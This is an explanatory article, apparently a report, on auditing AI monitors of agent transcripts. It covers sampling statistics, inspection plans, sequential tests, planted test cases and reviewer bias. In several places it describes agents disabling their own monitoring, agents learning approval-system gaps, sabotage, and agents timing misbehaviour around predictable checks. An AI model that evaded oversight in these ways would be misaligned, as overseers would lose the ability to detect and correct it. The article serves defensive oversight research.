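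*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the correction can fail when the judge is weak or when a calibration set is reused on a different model. The denominator r − f measures how well the judge separates good from bad. The variance of the estimate grows as 1/(r − f)², so halving the denominator roughly quadruples the variance. The denominator can also differ between models. For the same judge, it was 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. In Fiedler's simulations, when this difference was large enough, correcting the comparison between two models made it worse. In one corrected comparison on real test questions, the worse model came out ahead with high confidence.

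When violations are rare, even a small false positive rate can distort the measured share, as it did in the earlier example. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure but corrects it when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't require the AI to be accurate. People check a random sample, and the overseer uses the average difference between the human and AI verdicts to correct the AI's overall figure. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a later version with an adjustable weight λ. Counting a bad verdict as 1 and a harmless one as 0, it is

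estimate = λ × (AI's average over all cases) + average in the human sample of (human verdict − λ × AI verdict)

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary human-only estimate, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. Suppose the monitor flags 0.2% of all transcripts, and people check a random sample of 4,000 and find three misses and one false alarm. With λ = 1, the correction is (3 − 1)/4,000, or 0.05%, so the estimated base rate is 0.25%. A biased monitor does not bias the estimate, because the human sample measures the bias. A more accurate monitor narrows the confidence interval.

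With large samples and the best λ, the example monitor would cut the variance of the base-rate estimate to about 44% of what human checks alone would give, the same reduction as making 2.3 times as many human checks. The Rogan–Gladen correction would cut it only to about 78%. Using an AI judge can also increase the variance. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a benchmark of chatbot answers, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gave a higher variance than human-only checking for all seven.

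Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-labelled sample comes from the same population as the cases it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that its estimates become biased if the base rate has changed since people labelled the sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid after such a change, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results make this doubtful when the model under review changes.

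Fresh human labels are the safest solution to both problems. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated an AI judge whose errors depended on what the agent had done. Corrections based on 4,800 older labels were off by 0.077 on average. Human labels for a random 12% of the new runs reduced the error to about 0.02.

Neither method solves the problem that misses are rare. An overseer who verifies every flag already knows the monitor's false alarms and only needs to correct for errors in its clearances, which takes the same random sample as an elusion test. A second AI judge could help by reading many more clearances than people can, with people checking a random sample of its verdicts. But 300 random clearances contain only 0.15 misses on average, so people would usually have no misses from which to estimate how often the second judge fails. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which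 uses AI predictions to choose which cases people label, reports that on one dataset of rare events its confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

### When the human verdicts are wrong

All these formulas assume the human verdict is correct. In the Redgrave study, a single expert judged 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's verdicts and marked 73 as relevant. When the researchers later showed him the AI's reasons for disagreeing, he changed 10 more to relevant. Either he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or the AI's reasons persuaded him to change some verdicts that had been right. Cameron points out that the study can't show which.

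An overseer's false alarms can distort an audit more than the misses they overlook. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of the monitor's misses and wrongly calls one harmless transcript in 1,000 bad. If they read all 99,800 transcripts the monitor cleared, they would report 40 real misses and about 100 false ones. The monitor's recall would appear to be 52%, when it is actually 75%. Without the false alarms, it would appear to be 79%.

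This mistake is fairly easy to fix. Few misses are reported, so a second person can investigate each one. Finding the misses that the first reader overlooked is much harder, because they could be in any transcript that reader passed.

### Dividing 300 checks a week

Suppose the overseer already investigates all 200 flags as part of the job, and has 300 further checks a week for the audit. One reasonable way to divide them is this:

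| Checks | Where they go | Bad cases among them, on average | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Random draw from the 2,000 highest-scoring clearances | 3 | Find and count near misses |
| 120 | Random draw from the other 97,800 clearances | 0.01 | Look for confident errors |
| 27 | Confirmed flags, mixed in without labels | 27 | Measure how many bad cases readers catch |
| 3 | Second investigation of each reported miss | Up to 3 | Remove readers' false alarms |

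If a later filter discarded flags, some of the 150 should go to those first.

One week provides too little data to estimate the total well, so suppose the overseer combines 13 weeks in which the monitor and the agents stay the same. (*How should the rate of checking change as a monitor builds a record?* covers what to do when they change.) The overseer could use the 351 confirmed flags to estimate how often readers catch bad cases, to within about four percentage points if the true rate is 80%. Dividing the number of confirmed misses by this estimate allows for the misses that readers overlooked. The estimate is likely to be too high, though, because flagged misconduct is probably easier to spot than the kind the monitor missed.

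If readers made no mistakes, the 1,950 checks in the top group would find about 39 misses, giving an estimate of 40 a week, plus or minus 12. The 1,560 checks in the rest would have an 85% chance of finding nothing. If they found nothing, there could still be up to 188 misses a week there. The overseer's best estimate of recall would then be 79%, but the true figure could be as low as about 38%. If those checks found one miss, it would count as 63 a week, and the estimate of recall would drop to about 59%.

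Spreading the same 270 weekly checks evenly over all the clearances would find about two misses instead of 39 in 13 weeks. But with two misses found, recall could be as low as 42%, which is no worse than with sampling by score. This fits the minimum that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved. Sampling by score finds far more misses, but it can't give much more assurance about the cases where the monitor detects nothing wrong.

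Finding the misses in the top group is still valuable. At the earlier figures of $50,000 per miss and an 80% catch rate, each check there saves $800 on average and costs $20. An overseer who found these misses should read the whole group or lower the threshold, and could also use the 39 examples to improve the monitor.

If nothing changed and a year of the same checks found no misses in the low-scoring group, the overseer could say that recall was probably above about 62%. Even then, the checks would be very unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage that the monitor had scored as harmless, because 120 random checks would have only about a one in 800 chance of including that transcript in the week it appeared.

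## How should the rate of checking change as a monitor builds a record?

Factories have dealt with a similar problem. An inspector who has found 100 good parts in a row has reason to check less, but the machine could still go wrong the next day. In 1943, Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a rule for this, called a continuous sampling plan. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction f. As soon as one of these is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another i in a row are good (Hryniewicz, 2011, *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*).

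In an example from *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, an inspector of spot welds must find 116 good parts in a row before checking only one in 48.

### What Dodge's plan guarantees

Suppose a share p of the items is defective. Full inspection then lasts for u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) items on average, and sampling lasts for v = 1/(fp) items. The inspector checks all of the first group and a fraction f of the second, so the average fraction inspected is (u + fv)/(u + v), which simplifies to

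F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The inspector replaces each defective item with a good one, so the defect rate that gets through is p(1 − F). With i = 100 and f = 5%, the results are:

| Defect rate before inspection | Average share inspected | Defect rate that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.2% | 0.047% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.005% |

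The defect rate after inspection peaks near 1.5%, when about 2.5% of items are defective before inspection. If the machine produces more defects than that, fewer get through, because the inspector keeps finding them and returning to full inspection. The inspector can therefore promise a limit of about 1.5% without knowing how good the machine is.

An overseer who stops after one good case follows the same plan with i = 1 and f = 0. If 5% of the monitor's verdicts are wrong, this overseer has a 95% chance of finding the first verdict right and never checking again. All later errors then get through, even if the monitor gets much worse. Dodge's inspector would check about 3,400 items on average before first relaxing, then return to full inspection after about 400 more.

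Continued sampling alone is not enough. With i = 1 and f = 5%, the overseer would check only 5.2% of the verdicts, and 4.7% of all verdicts would remain uncorrected errors. The long initial run keeps a mediocre monitor under full inspection, while the sampling detects when a good monitor deteriorates.

### What the plan assumes

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every defect. Suppose the monitor is wrong 5% of the time, but the overseer catches only 13.6% of the errors in the verdicts checked, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's trial stopped dangerous commands. The overseer would find errors in only 0.68% of the verdicts checked, and would therefore check about 9% of verdicts instead of 90%. About 4.9% of all verdicts would be uncorrected errors. The formula would also no longer put an upper limit on the share of uncorrected errors, because a careless overseer misses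 most errors even when checking every verdict.

Dodge also assumed that production was in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as each item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. A single malfunctioning agent can violate this assumption.

Finally, the inspector must catch a defective item before it leaves the factory, which an overseer reading transcripts days later often can't do.

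### Why rare errors need much longer runs

With i = 100, the plan is nearly useless for checking a monitor's clearances. In the example week, 0.05% of clearances are misses, so the overseer would almost always find 100 good ones in a row and move on to sampling. If the monitor stopped flagging anything, the elusion rate would rise to 0.2%, but the overseer would check only about 6% of clearances, up from 5.2%.

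The overseer would need about 3,000 good clearances in a row to get a limit near 0.05% while still sampling 5%. Such a run would take about 7,000 checks on average with the example monitor, because misses would often interrupt it. Over the long term, the overseer would check about 19% of clearances, or 19,000 a week, which few overseers could manage.

Flags have the opposite problem. A quarter of them are wrong, so the overseer would practically never see 100 correct ones in a row and would keep checking every flag. That is reasonable when there are only 200 a week.

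### Switching rules

An overseer with a limited budget could instead raise or lower the number of checks according to recent results. Acceptance-sampling standards work this way. They divide production into lots, and an inspector accepts or rejects each lot on the basis of a random sample. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has three levels of inspection, with these rules for switching between them:

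| Current level | Change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tighten | Two of the last five or fewer lots fail |
| Tightened | Return to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal | Reduce | Ten lots in a row pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is desirable |
| Reduced | Return to normal | One lot fails or barely passes, or production becomes irregular |
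| Tightened | Stop using the procedure | Five lots fail before inspection returns to normal |

After the last of these changes, inspection under the standard can't resume until someone has taken corrective action. By design, a supplier needs at least ten good lots to earn reduced inspection but can lose it after one bad lot.

A textbook chapter, *Attribute Sampling Plans*, shows how much the levels differ. For a lot of about 2,000 items and an acceptable defect rate of 1.5%, normal inspection samples 125 items and accepts the lot if the sample has up to five defects. Tightened inspection also samples 125 items but allows only three defects. Reduced inspection samples 50 items and rejects the lot if the sample has five or more defects. If the sample has three or four, inspection returns to normal.

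If 4% of items were defective, a lot would have a 26% chance of passing tightened inspection, a 62% chance of passing normal inspection and a 95% chance of passing reduced inspection. About a third of such lots under reduced inspection would trigger a return to normal inspection. Reduced inspection is therefore safe only if the supplier has a good record and the inspector follows the switching rules.

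The US Army stopped supporting this standard in 1995, but civilian versions have kept its approach. According to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the international version, switching protects the customer when quality falls and can reward consistently good quality with cheaper inspection. The reward gives suppliers a reason to improve. A company could offer the same reward to its monitor's vendor, but the monitor has no such incentive.

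An overseer could treat each week as a lot. In the earlier audit plan, the overseer checks 150 of the 2,000 highest-scoring clearances each week and finds about three misses. Suppose a week fails if the overseer finds seven or more misses, and the overseer tightens checking after two failures in five weeks. If the monitor's miss rate stayed steady, chance alone would trigger tightening about once in five years. If the number of misses in that group doubled, the overseer would tighten checking after five or six weeks on average, and by then the monitor would have missed about 220 more bad transcripts than usual.

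The overseer should also find out why the misses occurred. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors can ease tightened inspection only after someone has corrected the cause of the defects. If the cause of the misses is not corrected, the monitor might have five good weeks only because the kind of misconduct it misses did not occur.

### Looking at the results after every check

Overseers will look at the results as they come in, but an ordinary 95% confidence limit holds only if they choose the sample size in advance. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) raises this problem for deployed classifiers, whose operators can stop or audit them at any time.

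Suppose a company requires an elusion rate below 0.1%, and a monitor's true rate is exactly 0.1%. The monitor has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no misses in 2,995 checks. If it fails, the overseer might continue to about 4,740 checks and allow one miss, then to 6,300 and allow two, then to 7,750 and allow three. The monitor has a 5% chance of passing each test on its own, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four. Further attempts would raise that chance.

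Sequential tests avoid this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains one kind as a bet against the hypothesis the tester hopes to reject. The odds would be fair if the hypothesis were true, so a large gain is evidence against it.

Here, the overseer would bet $1 against the hypothesis that the elusion rate is at least 0.1%. Each harmless clearance multiplies the stake by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each miss halves it. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The overseer can therefore look at the stake after every check and stop as soon as it reaches $20. Abraham Wald developed an early version of this method, the sequential probability ratio test. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the two methods are equivalent if Wald's test has no rule for stopping in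 favour of the hypothesis being tested.

With no misses, the stake would reach $20 after about 6,000 checks, and each miss would add about 1,400. The example monitor, whose true elusion rate is 0.05%, would need about 19,500 checks on average, or 65 weeks at 300 random clearances a week.

### When a good record delays the alarm

The overseer can also use a sequential test to detect deterioration. Suppose the bet is now that the elusion rate has risen from 0.05% to 0.5%. Each miss multiplies the stake by 10, and each harmless clearance reduces it by about 0.45%. If the stake starts at $1, two misses in quick succession would take it past $20 and raise the alarm. After 1,000 checks without a miss, however, the stake would be about one cent, and it would take four misses in quick succession to raise the alarm.

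Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, warned that after a long run with few defects, a great deal of bad material can pass before the inspector notices. One solution is a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Hryniewicz describes as a running score that can't fall below zero. In the betting version, the overseer never lets the stake fall below $1. Two misses within about 350 checks of each other would then always raise the alarm, however good the earlier record was.

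At 300 random checks a week, this rule would give a false alarm about once a year. If the elusion rate rose to 0.5%, the rule would usually raise the alarm within two weeks. A monitor's sudden failure is therefore much easier to detect than a small decline.

### Why audits should be unpredictable

An AI agent, unlike a machine, might change its behaviour when an inspector looks away. In July 2026, after an incident during internal use, OpenAI warned that a model working over long periods can learn the gaps in an approval system and use them to get around it. People who use agents to steal or sabotage can learn those gaps too.

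If the overseer checks every twentieth transcript, anyone who knows this can misbehave in the other 19 without being caught. Drawing one at random from each block of 20 is better, but anyone who learns that the check has happened knows that the rest of the block is safe. If each transcript has an independent 5% chance of selection, earlier checks don't help anyone predict the next one.

Even then, an agent that knows the current level of checking can exploit it. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a limit even without statistical control, though a different one from Dodge's. The worst case is an "evil demon" that behaves well during full inspection and badly as soon as sampling begins. The limit is

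(1/f − 1) / (i + 1/f)

With i = 100 and f = 5%, this is 19/120, or about 16%, roughly ten times Dodge's limit. On average, 19 bad items get through before the inspector catches one, and the demon then produces 100 good items to restore sampling.

Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published a plan in 1945 that keeps the average defect rate under a fixed limit even against such an opponent. In Girshick's description, the inspector divides each lot into N blocks of k items and checks one random item from each block. If the inspector finds m defective items, they check everything in the remaining blocks. The average defect rate after inspection can't exceed ((k − 1)/k) × (m/N). With 200 blocks of 20 and m = 3, the limit is about 1.4%. The US Census Bureau was using a similar plan in 1948 to control errors in coding and punching cards.

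But the opponent can still put many defects close together, so an individual lot can be much worse than the average. This matters for sabotage, where one bad transcript may do most of the damage.

An overseer can also choose whole batches at random. Under an ISO (2005) standard for suppliers with good records, chance decides whether a batch is inspected at all. An overseer could likewise check intensively on some randomly chosen days, however good the monitor's record. The overseer should draw the sample after the transcripts are complete and keep the schedule where agents can't read it. Random checks are much better at catching repeated misconduct than a single act. At a 5% rate of checking, someone who misbehaves once has a 95% chance of escaping selection, but someone who misbehaves 20 times has only a 36% chance of escaping it every time.

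### What should reset the record

A monitor's record is evidence about the monitor and the work that produced it, so it may no longer apply if either changes. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors return to full inspection after any defect. They also do so, even without a defect, if production stops for more than three operating days, the product's configuration changes, or conditions become unstable. Financial auditors similarly require evidence that a program has not changed before they rely on an old test of it.

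For an AI monitor, these changes should trigger a reset:

| Change | What to reset |
|---|---|
| New monitor version, prompt, threshold or later filter | The record for every kind of case the change could affect |
| New model being monitored | The record for that model's transcripts |
| Shift in the kind of work, such as from writing code to managing servers | The record for the new work |
| Interference with the monitor or its logs | Everything since the overseer last confirmed that monitoring was intact |

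A reset does not always have to cover the monitor's whole record. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US military, allows one characteristic of a product to be requalified while inspectors continue to skip lots for another. An overseer could similarly keep the monitor's record on deleted files after a change that affected only its detection of data theft. With a language model, though, a small change to the prompt can affect verdicts on apparently unrelated cases, so the overseer should test for such effects before keeping the old record.

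Frequent changes can prevent a record from building up. If a company changes its filters every two weeks and checks 300 random clearances a week, it never has more than 600 checks on the current version. Even if those checks found no misses, the upper limit on the elusion rate would be 0.5%, ten times the example monitor's true rate. The company could make fewer, larger changes, and could run each new version on bad transcripts from earlier audits to check that it still catches familiar misconduct.

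Interference is different because it can make the record itself false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. If an agent suppresses alerts, a week without alerts is no evidence of good behaviour. The overseer should discard the affected part of the record, find out how the interference happened, and rerun a working monitor on whatever transcripts survive. Until then, the overseer should return to the highest level of checking, and people should select and read the cases outside the system the agent could alter.

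## What keeps a human check from repeating the monitor's verdict?

Even a well-drawn sample cannot test a monitor if the person reading the cases simply agrees with its verdicts. A reader who accepted every clearance would find no misses in 2,995 checks, and the usual formula would then put the elusion rate below 0.1%, however many bad transcripts the monitor had let through. Researchers have tested several ways to make the reader's judgement more independent, though mostly on tasks unlike reading transcripts.

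### Judging the case before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to hide the monitor's verdict until the reader has recorded their own. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include using checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

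Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

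When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if they used the forcing designs. The table shows how often each group found the right ingredient in those cases. It also shows what those rates would mean if someone read every clearance in the example week, in which the monitor misses 50 of 200 bad transcripts.

| How people worked | Right answer when the AI was wrong | Misses they would find | Monitor's apparent recall |
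|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 24.5 | 86% |
| With a forcing design | 27% | 13.5 | 92% |
| With the suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 4 | 97% |

The monitor's true recall is 75% in every row, but it appears higher when readers defer more. The error would be in the same direction for transcripts, although they are very different from meal photographs.

The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. Accuracy over all the questions was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). People caught more of the AI's mistakes with forcing, but they probably offset that gain by rejecting some of its good advice.

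Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to rely less on wrong advice in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that asks its readers which design they prefer may therefore choose the one that protects them least from wrong advice. Only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly with the forcing designs on the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement.

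Hiding the verdict is harder when a reader works through a queue of flags, because every transcript in the queue is known to have been flagged. The overseer would have to mix in cleared transcripts without labels. Adding 200 random clearances to the week's 200 flags would double the reading. The reader would also lose the monitor's pointer to the suspicious passage, and finding that passage in a long transcript could take hours.

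A compromise is to give readers a fixed time to reach a first verdict, then show them the monitor's reasons and let them revise their verdict. The overseer should keep both verdicts and compare them on cases with known answers, to see whether readers move towards the monitor's verdict only when it is right or also when it is wrong.

### Making readers answer for their accuracy

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for evidence first. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which 181 people worked with an automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy or for their overall performance showed less automation bias than those who did not.

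The same approach failed with professionals. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers did, checked more, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check carefully. The researchers may also have had little effect because the pilots already felt strongly responsible.

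Holding readers accountable for the wrong thing can also backfire. Counting closed cases rewards them for agreeing with the monitor, and punishing them only for the bad transcripts they miss encourages them to call every ambiguous transcript bad. Judging readers on accuracy avoids both problems, but the employer then needs to know the right answers, which it seldom does for cleared transcripts.

Another option is to require readers to explain their decisions. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person can approve or reject an AI's work without understanding any of it. He proposes that every important decision include a condition that would have reversed it, stated so that someone else can test it. A reader who clears a large upload might write that they would have called it theft if the destination server had not belonged to the company. A second person could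 check who owns the server in a few minutes.

A reader can still invent a condition after the fact, but that condition can be tested and may fail, unlike a bare approval. Lumbroso's favourable examples come from his own projects, and he presents them as illustrations rather than controlled evidence. Nobody has yet shown that writing such conditions makes reviewers defer less, and it would certainly slow each review.

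### Showing readers what the monitor gets wrong

Warning people that an automated aid might fail is a weak substitute for having them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave this warning to all the students in their study, which used the Berlin space-capsule simulation. During training, half the students also encountered two faults that the aid did not report, and the researchers made sure they learned about both.

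In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the second group had learned from the training.

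The lesson was very specific, however. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked no harder for faults when the aid reported none. The 2008 percentages are rough because they come from only 23 students, but the two experiments are consistent with each other.

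Overseers see false flags every week, which should teach them to check flags. To learn to doubt clearances, they need to see transcripts that the monitor wrongly cleared, and they will almost never come across one by chance. The misses that audits uncover are therefore valuable training material. They can't prepare anyone for a kind of miss that no audit has found, though, and it is unclear how often people would need a refresher, because the Berlin researchers tested their students on the same day as the training.

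General education about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. As NEJM Clinician reports, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions.

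Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in health care, reports average scores of 73.3% for physicians who received the flawed suggestions and 84.9% for the others. The errors affected three of the six cases. If those three account for the whole difference, the physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored about 23 percentage points lower on them. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but the flawed suggestions still had a large effect on physicians who had taken it.

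### Taking the monitor away for a while

People may also watch a machine better after doing its job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants fly a simulator for three half-hour sessions while an automated routine watched the engines. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing the routine's failures. Some participants then watched the engines by hand for ten minutes. After the routine took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

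The researchers gave this manual period either to everyone in a group or only to people who had been monitoring badly. Both methods worked. The second avoids interrupting good monitors, but it requires a way to tell who is monitoring badly.

Manual work can be less accurate than work with an automated aid. *Automation*, a report on an experiment by Skitka, found that people handled ordinary events correctly 88.67% of the time with an aid and 83.68% without one. An AI monitor's overseer can avoid most of that loss by leaving the monitor running and hiding its output from the person doing the check. The main drawback is then the time that person spends on it.

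A more serious difficulty is that the overseer would have almost nothing to find. Malfunctions occurred regularly in the simulator task, but 50 random transcripts from the example week contain 0.1 bad ones on average. Most overseers would see only harmless transcripts in a day of manual reading, which might make them more relaxed. To make a manual session useful, the overseer would have to plant extra bad transcripts.

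### False bombs in airport luggage

Airports have long used planted cases. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. This gives screeners more threats to find, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, 2019). Screeners also get regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

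Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of the projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

It is much harder to say how many real threats those screeners would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the airport's projected images. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse.

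Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates performance on real threats. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the rest, since (88 − 34)/66 is 0.82. But even a realistic image can be easier to find than a carefully hidden bomb.

Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful, partly because screeners who catch more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. This supports using planted cases to compare readers with each other, but it doesn't directly show that projection helps screeners catch real bombs. Showing that would require comparing detection of real threats, or of covert test objects in real bags, with and without projection. They did not make this comparison, so the benefit for real threats is still inferred from feedback and from the effect of rarity.

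The study also suggests how to make better planted transcripts. Screeners found 8% of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat inside a bag and 65% when it had placed it among loose items in a tray. A bad command should likewise look more natural in a long, messy transcript of real work than in a short one written for the purpose. Some planted cases should still go into simple transcripts, because readers who learned that tests never appear there might stop reading them carefully.

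Readers who recognise the tests can get high scores without being good at finding misconduct. They may start looking for signs of tampering instead of theft. An overseer can check for this by occasionally asking readers which cases they think were planted. If their guesses are much better than chance, the scores are probably too high.

If the overseer adds 15 planted transcripts to 300 random clearances each week, the share of bad cases rises from 0.05% to nearly 5%. After 13 weeks, the overseer can estimate the readers' catch rate to within about six percentage points if the rate is near 80%. Preparing the planted transcripts at the earlier figure of $500 each would cost $7,500 a week, more than the $6,000 spent on reading the 300 real ones. Reusing old misses is cheaper, though readers may remember them.

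In that mixture, 99 of every 100 bad transcripts are planted tests, so a reader who finds real sabotage would have good reason to assume it was planted and treat it casually. The system should therefore require the same response to every bad case, and reveal that a case was planted only after the reader has submitted a verdict. The overseer must also exclude planted cases from the count of real misses.

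### Testing the whole chain

In its trial, Anthropic planted a dangerous command to test people's decisions on permission prompts. Planting a transcript at the start of the pipeline can test the monitor, the later filters and the reviewer together, and show how long they take.

The companies' published tests of offline monitoring cover less of the process from monitor to human reviewer. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. According to GovAI, Anthropic does not report how many of those transcripts reach a person after the later filtering stage, which discarded 95% of one monitor's flags.

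OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose that 20 of 100 bad transcripts are crude and 80 are subtle, and that employees report ten of the crude ones. A monitor that flags all the crude transcripts and half of the subtle ones would catch everything the employees reported, but its true recall would be only 60%.

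GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that the whole process catches. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' transcripts and the monitor flags 90% of the attacks in them. Filters then pass half of those flags to reviewers, who escalate 80% of them. The process catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 32% of attacks, although the company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90%.

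These figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble what a misaligned model would do, as GovAI also stresses. This is harder to achieve than in airport screening, because security staff know what a gun looks like, while the people who construct synthetic attacks have to guess how a capable agent would hide its sabotage. They are likely to construct attacks they would recognise themselves, and a reviewer with similar training will probably recognise them too. The escalation test also works only if reviewers do not know which transcripts are synthetic.

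### Can a second AI do the checking?

An AI checker doesn't get tired after 50 cases, but it too can defer to the verdict it is checking. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in code. The models received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true, while others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The study covered eleven model configurations and 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions.

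False assurances reduced accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79% because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

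The models could usually have recognized that the assurances were false. In its answers, Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The likely explanation is that the model looks for the problem an alarm describes but moves on after an assurance. A few models behaved differently, including one that called nearly every function flawed, which left little room for the claims to change its verdicts.

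If the same pattern holds for transcripts, a second AI that sees the monitor's verdicts will treat flags as alarms and re-examine them, though people read those anyway. It will treat clearances as assurances and accept them, including any problems the monitor missed. The study used short pieces of C and C++ code and notes about specific operations, so the size of the effect may well differ for transcripts.

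Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 18 percentage points in the first set of functions, but in a new set the gain shrank to about eight points and was no longer statistically significant. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes also did little against false assurances. Buçinca and colleagues had tried the same remedy on people.

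A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and a second call made the judgement using a list of the claims that had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. The method doubles the number of calls. Showing the failed claims seemed to work better than silently removing them.

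For monitoring, an easier solution is to withhold the first monitor's verdict. Suppose a second AI reads all 99,800 clearances in the example week without being told that the monitor cleared them. If it has the same error rates as the monitor and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it will find about 37 of the 50 misses and raise about 50 false alarms. A person could easily check those 87 flags. A random sample of 87 clearances would contain only 0.04 misses on average.

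But the two systems' mistakes may be related. If the second AI recognises only a tenth of what the first one missed, it will find five misses instead of 37, and the combined recall will be 78% instead of 94%. Two copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same things. In the Hugging Face investigation, a second reviewer running on the same model as the first made the first reviewer's misleading summary worse. An overseer can measure the overlap by giving the second AI bad transcripts that the first has cleared and counting how many it catches.

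### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

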